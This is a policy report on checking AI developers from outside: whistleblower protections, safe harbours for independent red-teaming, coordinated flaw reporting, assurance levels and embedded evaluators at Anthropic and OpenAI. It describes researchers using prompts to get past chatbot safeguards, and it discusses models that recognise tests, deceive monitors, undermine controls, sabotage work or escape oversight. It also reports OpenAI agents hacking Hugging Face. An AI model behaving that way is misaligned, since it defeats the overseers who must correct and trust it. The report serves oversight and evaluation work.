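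The third weakness Sayidali and colleagues find concerns equity. A court might decide that cancelling a whistleblower's shares is retaliation under the proposals, or it might treat the value of shares in a private company as too speculative to compensate. If a court counts only salary as pay, double back pay is also worth less than it sounds to someone who earns mostly shares. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding one sentence that expressly forbids companies from taking back equity as punishment. That seems an obvious improvement, since a threat to equity did much to start the debate.

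### What employers could lose

Employers have legitimate reasons to want limits on these rights. A report about a model may reveal training methods valuable to rivals. SB 53 deals with this fairly carefully. Employees can report to only a few kinds of recipient, and their reports are exempt from public-records requests. Before state officials pass a report on, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

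Grassley's bill has no comparable safeguards. It protects disclosures to any of the 535 members of Congress, which raises the risk that secrets will leak. The lack of rules could also hurt employees. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they reveal trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Grassley's bill protects only "lawful" acts. A company could therefore argue that an engineer who handed over confidential documents about a danger that broke no law had violated trade-secret law and lost the bill's protection. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to reports of danger if employees use a secure channel.

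Some reports would contain dangerous information. A biologist who wants to prove that a model gives working instructions for a virus may have to attach the instructions. SB 53 lets covered employees go to any federal authority, and Grassley's bill would let people go to any regulatory or law enforcement agency, but few of these agencies have secure systems for such material or staff who could assess it. Naming one suitable office to receive these reports would reassure employers and give whistleblowers a better chance of reaching someone who understands their report.

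Employees also make mistakes. Halden's engineer may not know that another team disconnected the server that morning. SB 53 and the federal bill both protect honest errors if the belief was reasonable, because few employees could prove a danger from what they see in their own jobs. When a report is mistaken, the company still has to answer officials' questions about a problem that doesn't exist. This could happen often in AI, where experts disagree so widely about the risks that many beliefs count as reasonable.

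Bad faith is harder to detect. An employee who expects to lose the job could send in a report and then call the dismissal retaliation. The company would have to meet a high standard of proof, and outsiders would struggle to tell which side was right. OpenAI, for example, says that its dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026 had nothing to do with her objections to a product launch. But SB 53 lets companies discipline employees for conduct unrelated to their reports, even while a temporary court order is in force, and a company with good records should be able to show its reasons. The EU directive also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report or publicly disclose false information. Congress could copy that rule without discouraging honest employees very much.

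These are good arguments for secure channels and clear rules about documents, but weaker arguments for protecting only a few employees, since a member of the safety team can leak a secret or make a mistake as easily as anyone else.

### Congress since August

Sayidali and colleagues published their proposals in August 2026, when the defence bill seemed to offer the best chance of a vote. Grassley's own bill had not moved since the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions in May 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), a guide updated in June. Supporters had tried to move it along with a letter from 22 groups to that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, which the Senate Judiciary Committee describes in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees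 approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill, which draws on a Senate committee's version from June and the version the House passed in July. The committee did not mention AI whistleblowers in its announcement.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act left out the June draft's section on whistleblowers, and none of the nine sections in the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office deals with employees.

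SB 53's whistleblower provisions might survive the act's override of state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, because they are in California's Labor Code and the override does not list employee protection. But they would probably lose much of their value if federal law cancelled SB 53's duties on developers. There would be no breaches of those duties to report, and the provisions would protect covered employees only when their reports met the catastrophic-risk threshold. California's general whistleblower law would protect employees who reported that a company had broken the new federal rules, but an employee in a state with a weaker law might have no protection.

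## The case for protecting outside researchers

Anyone with an account can look for flaws in a released AI model. Supporters of outside research want academics, journalists and hobbyists to be free to do this, and to publish what they find, without the developer's permission.

Such people are more numerous and varied than any hired team. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that a developer's own safety staff may be too few and too similar to represent its users around the world. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

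Unlike employees and contractors, outsiders also owe the developer nothing and can ask questions the company would rather avoid. Developers invite some outsiders to test their models, but Longpre and colleagues describe programmes that admit few people, seem to favour those with contacts inside the company and often don't reply to applicants.

People who test without an invitation have to worry about the company's terms of service and about laws written to stop hackers.

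### A psychologist tests a safeguard

Suppose Halden advertises that its chatbot will not help teenagers hide an eating disorder. A psychologist at an American university who treats patients with eating disorders doubts the claim. She writes 400 test conversations based on her clinical experience and plans to publish the results.

Her problems start before the first conversation, because Halden's terms of service forbid users to seek harmful content. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models. The companies wrote these terms to deter malicious users. They often said in their documentation that they welcomed independent research, but did not explain when they would allow it. A cautious university lawyer might therefore stop the study before it starts.

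She goes ahead, and after 150 conversations Halden suspends her account without giving a reason. She also loses access for her other projects. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one of their co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, who had reported that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and a company may also block the credit card and email address needed to open another account. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they compared.

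The psychologist opens a second account and finishes the study. The safeguard fails in 60 of the 400 conversations, or 15%. She sends a draft to Halden, whose lawyers reply that she used the company's computers without authorisation.

They are relying on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access they have, and it lets companies sue for losses. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. That should protect the first 150 conversations, which she held while her account was valid. Halden has a better argument about the other 250, which took place after it had shut her out. She might well win, but defending the case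 would cost far more than the study did.

The lawyers also cite section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans getting around technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Halden claims that its login system and the chatbot's safeguards are both such locks.

A researcher who risks a ban for publishing a study could publish anyway, drop the study, or show it only to a few colleagues. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers share sensitive findings privately and that some choose safer topics from the start. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) attribute this behavior to an implicit threat to ban people who expose flaws.

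It is hard to measure how much research this prevents. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal conversations with people who had chosen to test AI systems, which they acknowledge leaves out anyone the risks had scared away. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group, told the Copyright Office that the many signatures on a letter calling for legal protection showed a likely chilling effect, but signatures are better evidence of worry than of abandoned studies. Evidence from social media research is more direct. In 2023 the news site Ars Technica reported that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk would sue them.

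### A legal promise and an access promise

Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI developers voluntarily adopt a safe harbour for good-faith research. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. The proposal has two parts because a company can punish a researcher by taking legal action or by suspending her account.

In the legal part, a developer promises not to sue or threaten anyone who follows its published rules for researchers. It agrees to treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, not to bring claims under the DMCA, and to waive any terms of service that would forbid the research. If someone else sues a researcher, the developer makes it known that the work was done in good faith.

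In the access part, the developer promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It may not restrict research on the grounds that the results could hurt the company. It must offer independent and timely review of access applications and let suspended researchers appeal. If it has punished good-faith work, it must restore the researchers' accounts.

If Halden made only the legal promise, it couldn't sue the psychologist but could still end her study at conversation 150. She could finish the study under the access promise alone, but Halden could then sue her for publishing it.

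In return, researchers would have to test only the systems covered by the rules, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not disrupt the service or deliberately look at other people's data. If they came across such data by accident, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for security research in 2024, but reserved the "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company could therefore withdraw its protection just when a finding embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of the legal promise is that companies give up this discretion.

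Even a well-written promise binds only the company that makes it. A prosecutor could still bring charges, and some tests might be crimes. For example, a researcher who checks whether an image generator blocks sexual images of children may create an illegal image if the block fails. Longpre and colleagues would leave such cases to governments, which could pass a law or announce that they will not prosecute.

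### What security researchers already have

People who look for security flaws in ordinary software once faced the same threats but have since won considerable protection. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, the research must aim to find or fix a security flaw, avoid harm to the public and serve mainly to make the kind of device or service being tested safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner does not qualify.

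The psychologist would have trouble relying on this policy, because bad advice about eating is not obviously a security flaw. Another part of the policy helps her more, because under it, breaking a restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge. But the policy does not stop Halden from suing her, and a later administration could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

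Security researchers also have an exemption from section 1201 of the DMCA. The Librarian of Congress grants such exemptions for three years at a time, and in the 2024 round AI researchers asked for one to study biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), opponents said the exemption would be too broad and the technology was too new for rules. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency supported the researchers and accepted their evidence of a chilling effect.

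The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024 on the advice of Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office. Perlmutter agreed that the research was important but concluded that an exemption would not help, because the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201.

This was only a partial defeat. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains, the Office also found that several common research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. These include prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards and opening a new account after a ban. Halden's DMCA threat is therefore weak, though a court could disagree with the Office. The Center warns that other techniques, such as breaking encryption for research unrelated to security, probably remain illegal.

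| Obstacle | Research on security flaws | Research on other harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Many companies permit it under published rules | Often forbidden, unless the company has a broader safe harbour |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Federal policy against charging good-faith research; companies can still sue | No clear research policy, but breaking terms of service is not enough for a federal charge; companies can still sue |
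| DMCA section 1201 | Exemption, renewable every three years | No exemption, but several common techniques fall outside the law |

The U.S. Copyright Office has begun considering the next round of exemptions. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, it intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so security researchers will probably keep theirs until October 2030. Supporters of new exemptions had until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence.

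Perlmutter's reasoning strengthens the case for the 2024 proposal. If the main obstacle is a company's control of its platform, an exemption from copyright law can't remove it. The company has to give up some of that control, either voluntarily or because a legislature requires it.

### Telling everyone affected

A researcher who is free to report a flaw still has to know whom to tell. The psychologist would naturally write to Halden, but the makers of a school counselling app that uses Halden's model without saying so may also need to know, as may the developers of rival chatbots that fail in the same way. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out that flaws often transfer between similar systems, while researchers tend to tell only one developer or nobody.

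Their article summarises *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors that adapts methods from software security. Researchers would use a standard flaw report, which identifies the system, when it was tested, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. Tags would help the recipient decide how urgent the report is. Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, the report should also state how often the flaw appears. The psychologist would report 60 failures in 400 conversations and describe how she chose the conversations. Halden could then repeat her tests, and the company would find it harder to dismiss her findings as a few strange answers.

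Each developer would publish rules on what researchers may test and how, and would give legal protection to those who follow them. It would also let researchers submit reports anonymously and discuss them with staff. Longpre and Appel found that many companies offered only an email address. Companies that paid bug bounties, which are rewards for finding flaws, often paid only for security flaws.

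A new disclosure coordination centre would pass each report of a flaw to everyone who might need to act on it, including other developers, companies that build products on the models and websites that host them. Software security has had a similar body since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The AI centre could also help decide when a researcher should publish. If a flaw affects five models and only one has been fixed, publishing it could expose users of the other four.

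This system suits AI flaws less well than software flaws. A software company can often patch a hole completely. Halden might reduce its chatbot's failure rate from 15% to 4% but never reach zero, or it might fix this problem and create another. If researchers had to wait for a complete fix, they might never publish. A fixed deadline is therefore more important for AI, even though some flaws will become public while people can still exploit them.

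### Companies and rules that have adopted these ideas

OpenAI was the first company to respond to the 2024 proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. Other companies have limited their safe harbours to security research. The one that IBM (2025) published in February defines good-faith research as testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", so the psychologist's study would probably fall outside it.

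The most direct adoption in the United States came from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other businesses. In January 2026 it launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026), a standard text that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if third parties sue them. CyberScoop reported that HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, meant the text to build on the Justice Department's policy.

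HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* among the recommendations its text follows. Under that text, a company may not decide by itself that a researcher acted in bad faith, and may not withdraw protection retroactively.

Customers have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, while its older safe harbour for security research is on by default for new programmes. Adopting the AI version doesn't change which systems researchers may test, so a company could display the badge and leave its main chatbot out. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't show Anthropic has adopted the AI version. The announced commitments cover the legal promise fairly well but don't include restoring suspended accounts.

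The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* comes closer to combining both promises. Under its safety chapter, signatories give some independent evaluators free access and agree not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must respect users' data, avoid endangering the public and follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws. But the developer chooses which applicants qualify, and the psychologist would have no protection if she tested the chatbot without applying.

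American states have focused on developers' duties. Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbours, reviewed ten state bills on frontier AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found no safe harbour for security researchers who use AI in their work. Those researchers use a model to find flaws in other software, so they face a different problem from people who test the model itself. California's SB 53 gives neither group a right to test or publish.

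### Access as a legal right

Voluntary promises depend on a company's goodwill, and the company can withdraw them for future research. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, instead gives researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A national regulator decides which researchers may see non-public data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to children or elections, and they must publish the results free of charge. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must suggest another way to provide the data. The act also gives a wider group of researchers access to public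 data.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act. One involved X's terms of service, which had forbidden eligible researchers from collecting its public data themselves. Under a law like this, terms that obstruct research can create legal trouble for the company instead of the researcher.

The act would need changes to work well for AI. It covers only the services that the Commission designates as very large, and it gives researchers a right to data but no right to test a model. Public data is also less useful for studying chatbots because their conversations, unlike most social media posts, are private. A version for AI developers could give approved researchers anonymised records of how people use the model and an account that the company may not suspend without the regulator's agreement.

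A legal right of access would also have to take effect faster than the EU's did. The detailed rules on access to non-public data under the Digital Services Act took effect only in October 2025, three years after the EU adopted the act. A regulator that admits only members of research organisations would also turn away many journalists and self-taught testers, so a legal right of this kind would work best alongside a safe harbour.

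### Whether a safe harbour shelters misuse

Developers have a serious reason to hesitate before promising not to ban researchers. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison could claim to be testing whether the model provides them, and a company that had made that promise might wait too long to act.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person did, judged afterwards and, if necessary, in court. Someone who sold a flaw, used it against other people or never reported it would have broken the rules and could still be sued. This argument is convincing for the legal promise. Developers give up very little by making it, since criminals are unlikely to worry about a lawsuit over terms of service.

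The access promise is riskier, because the company has to decide about an account while someone is using it. A toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same questions, and the company can't take back a dangerous answer if it later learns who was asking. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, non-profits or government bodies vet researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and would be responsible for any misuse that the developer traced to those keys. The University of Michigan has been a similar intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Companies unwilling to share control could instead set up a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

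Vetting makes misuse less likely, but it weakens the main argument for relying on outsiders. An organisation that is held responsible for misuse will prefer people with credentials, so it might reject an artist such as Southen. Longpre and colleagues also admit that developers could choose a few partners and exclude their critics.

Vetting should be stricter for more dangerous tests. The psychologist's tests could produce bad advice, but a determined person could find most of it elsewhere, so a fair appeal after the suspension would be enough. Testing whether a model could help someone spread a virus should require advance approval and a secure way to report the results. Strict vetting would exclude few useful testers in that case, because only specialists could tell whether the model's instructions would work.

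## What access an outside check needs

The psychologist could test Halden's chatbot from an ordinary account. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done the same with the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face hack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model, as most did until recently, could not have caught the problem behind the hack, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. (It was preparing to do such work itself when it published the article.)

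Developers have good reasons to hesitate to give outside evaluators full access. An evaluator who can read everything can also leak it, and thieves who fail to break into a developer may try the evaluator instead. How much access is worth that risk depends on which claim the evaluator is testing.

### Four kinds of access

The most basic access is the ability to query the public model. This is enough to disprove a claim about safeguards, or to rerun a published test if the developer has described the conditions properly.

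Public queries reveal much less about what a model could do without its safeguards. If Halden's chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the information or its safeguards are blocking the answer. Apollo Research (2026) says tests based only on a model's answers are useful for a preliminary assessment but are weak evidence about deception if the model can recognise a test.

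Some developers let evaluators query a version of the model with few safeguards, or read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The version with few safeguards shows what someone could get by stealing the weights or finding a way past the filters. If that version can't help someone make a nerve agent, the public depends less on Halden's filters. Companies often hide or summarise the reasoning for ordinary users, but it may reveal that the model suspected a test or planned to mislead someone. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is weaker evidence, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

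OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, planning for biological laboratory work and offensive hacking.

Internal data can help evaluators explain a model's behaviour. This includes training data, transcripts of earlier tests and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training). A model might do well on a test of honesty because it is honest, or because its training rewarded it for passing similar tests. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises this doubt about developers' own tests of whether models behave as intended. An evaluator with access can search the training data for similar tests and use the checkpoints to find out when the behaviour appeared.

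Checking claims about conduct requires evidence about the company, such as documents, logs, interviews and records of past incidents. Apollo points out that many risks depend on the controls around a model, including whether a company monitors every internal use and how it responds to an alarm.

Evidence from a company varies in quality. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Existing documents are the hardest to tailor to the reviewer because they were written before the review. Interviews allow follow-up questions, but employees may misremember or choose their words carefully.

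An evaluator can test whether an incident log is complete by sampling the raw monitoring records and checking whether the serious events in them were logged.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's reasoning, and gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed companies instead of individual models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone was about to release a model. That schedule suits internal models, which may never be released.

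### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which differ in how much time and access the auditor has.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks, with limited non-public information and heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly whether a particular system has the properties the company claims | Feasible; the best existing practice |
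| 2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Whether the claim fits a broader assessment of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Access across the company's relevant systems and procedures, with fewer assumptions | Whether the claim holds across that whole range, though deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Continuous verification | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything material | Not yet feasible |

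Suppose Halden claims that none of its models, including those it uses only internally, can break into a well-defended network without human help. At level 1, auditors spend three weeks testing what Halden describes as its most capable model. The model fails every attempt, so the claim passes. But the auditors have taken Halden's word that it has no stronger model.

At level 2, auditors might also read Halden's internal list of models, interview researchers and examine records of large training runs. Suppose they find a stronger model that one research team has used for a month, and it breaks into the test network in three of 20 attempts. The claim would then be false, even though the level 1 auditors made no mistake in their tests. If the level 2 auditors found no such model, the claim would be much better supported, but Halden could still have left one off the list.

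A level 3 audit would compare the list with records from all of Halden's relevant systems. At level 4, auditors would also have to rule out forged records and secret training on rented computers. Brundage and colleagues want developers and governments to fund research and trial audits to make the two highest levels possible.

A level 4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a model was dangerous, so a high level doesn't mean that a model is safe. To keep conclusions current, Brundage and colleagues would occasionally review slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance, in depth. They would combine this with new reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

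### Anthropic's terms for METR

The arrangement closest to employee-level access began in October 2026, when Anthropic admitted six METR staff to its offices. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company shows evaluators evidence it considers too sensitive to publish, such as how much computing power it uses, and the evaluators publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

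The six METR employees can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. They work on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported, but it can require redactions.

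Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR itself had much weaker terms until recently. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the older arrangement, which still governed the review when METR published it on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or block it entirely. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a veto matters most when a finding is damaging, and this review did not test how Anthropic would use its veto in that case.

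Anthropic said its power to redact under the new arrangement was narrow. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access assessment published in November, the company could redact "any non-public information", and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A company with that power has little need to veto a report, because it can leave in a conclusion and remove the evidence for it.

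METR's published principles for working with companies partly compensate for this. They call for METR to keep the right to disclose whether a company has made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR put both facts at the top of the November assessment and added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

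These principles let readers judge how much they are taking on trust, but not check the conclusion. They work only if the company agrees to them before the evaluator starts.

### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilot agreements with four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce, one of the four organisations, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

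The four assessors have different tasks:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for success), including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
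| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Embedded researchers who use Goodfire's own software to analyse the models' internal workings |

Apollo Research has the most clearly defined task. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas to examine, and OpenAI has turned each into a claim that evidence could contradict. One claim is that models have not tried to undermine controls during internal use, which a single confirmed attempt would refute.

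METR can choose its own priorities and experiments, but only within the training run the agreement covers. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which would make it closer to a second-party assessment. He welcomes the programme and considers all four choices good. He thinks it plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord but falls short of Altman's promise.

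Transluce has published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in unusual detail. Its staff will work at OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices, though they can use some of their own tools and tests. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to give it.

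In its final report, Transluce will publicly disclose what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to grant requests. Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### What assessors at OpenAI can publish

Transluce controls the wording of its report, but it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model was deceiving OpenAI's monitors, it couldn't tell the public, though the board's safety committee would receive the full finding. OpenAI has an interest in keeping unreleased products secret, but a ban on all results is much broader than necessary. OpenAI could have let Transluce describe a dangerous behaviour without naming the model or explaining how it was trained.

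Apollo will publish two reports, and its agreement with OpenAI limits redactions more carefully. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Apollo faces a stricter rule on what employees tell it. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that nobody had read a monitor's alerts for a month, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish that. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

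The rule protects OpenAI from a careless or mistaken remark. It also gives the company influence over the evidence that an assessor of its conduct needs most. How much that influence matters depends largely on whether Apollo can get the relevant logs without asking the people whose conduct they record.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable if the report describes a flaw that attackers could still use, and outside researchers wait before publishing for the same reasons. A delay is harder to defend if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime.

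Transluce did not say whether either side could end its pilot early. A company may not need to dismiss a critical assessor, because it can let the agreement expire. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so OpenAI will know the first report's findings when it decides how much access to give next time.

### How evaluators protect secrets

Evaluators are attractive targets for thieves, especially if they work with several developers. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers searched its systems for weaknesses and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes neither attack reached sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more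 on security.

METR limits the damage from a leak by restricting what its own staff know. Under its confidentiality policy as of February 2026, it sorts information into six levels, ranging from public to open only to certain people inside the organisation. An unreleased model gets a codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers who evaluate it can query it or read its answers.

The policy also covers less obvious leaks. Staff should not put sensitive details in calendar event titles, because screens outside meeting rooms display them. They should not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, since a persistent questioner could work out by elimination which models it can access. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

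Secrecy limits public debate. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information to comment on developers. The outsiders who know most about a company's risks therefore have to stay out of many arguments about those risks, except through reports that the company has had the chance to redact.

Sensitive files are safer when evaluators work on the developer's premises. If evaluators use the developer's computers, the most sensitive files never leave its network, and a break-in at METR would expose less. But the developer may then be able to see which files the evaluators open, and could infer what they suspect.

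For exceptionally sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues also suggest that a few members of the audit team could examine it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system could analyse it and give the auditors only a summary. The second method would make the audit depend on the truthfulness of another model's output. METR faced this difficulty when it used an OpenAI model to help investigate OpenAI's agents.

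Companies can also write a full risk report for the evaluator and a redacted one for the public, and have the evaluator compare them. METR (2025) did this for Anthropic's report on sabotage, the risk that a model would secretly undermine the company's work. It concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. METR again had the private version, along with extensive other data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

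This is a sensible compromise. Readers still can't see the missing evidence, but they know someone outside the company has read it and approved the cuts. Brundage and colleagues also propose sending unredacted audit reports to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, who could act on a finding that the public never saw.

### Proving which model answered

An evaluator who queries a model over the internet can't tell which model is replying. Halden could direct the evaluator's questions to a safer version than the one its customers use. Cryptographic systems such as FlashProve can rule out this substitution without revealing the model's weights.

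Such proofs generally work in three steps. First, Halden publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the weights. The string does not reveal the weights, but it ties Halden to them, because it is practically impossible to find other weights that produce the same string. Next, the evaluator sends a question, and Halden returns the answer with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. Finally, the evaluator checks the proof against the published string. Halden could not produce a valid proof if it had used a different model.

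The main practical obstacle has been that generating a proof usually takes far more computing power than generating the answer. An evaluator could reduce the computing needed by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers. Halden would have to commit to every answer before it learned which ones the evaluator had chosen.

A valid proof shows only that a particular model gave a particular answer. It does not show that the answer was safe, that the model would behave the same way outside a test, or how Halden trained the model. Customers might still receive a different model unless their answers came with proofs tied to the same commitment. If the proof covers only the weights, Halden could also change the filters around the model without invalidating the proof.

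The proof would not have helped with Halden's claim about hacking either, because the level 1 auditors did test the model that Halden gave them. The stronger model was elsewhere in the company. Cryptographic proofs are most useful to people such as the psychologist, who have no other way to confirm which model they tested. An embedded evaluator may be able to check the company's systems directly.

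### Whether private evidence is enough

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, has a more basic objection to relying on a few trusted people to check the evidence in private. She argues that without settled methods for measuring the risk that humans lose control of AI, an evaluator's conclusion is largely a matter of judgement, and society can't develop safety standards from judgements that nobody else can examine.

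METR's November assessment supports this argument. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. One careful reader can establish that a company skipped a test, but experts need to be able to debate ambiguous evidence in public, and redactions prevent that.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for its redactions, which it described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing such details might increase the risks that METR was there to assess. But this argument justifies hiding training methods more than how a model behaved in a safety test. A redaction agreement could require a stronger reason to remove test results than to remove training methods.

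More evaluators would also help. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If the public can't see the evidence, a second team with the same access could repeat the tests and publish its own interpretation, including any disagreements with the first team.

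## What outside checks have found so far

The best evidence of what outside checks can add comes from three investigations that METR led in 2026. It examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, whether AI agents inside four companies could escape human control, and how OpenAI's agents behaved when they hacked Hugging Face. The companies had already published something on each subject, so readers can see what METR's access added. Because METR led all three investigations, any blind spots it has will affect all of them.

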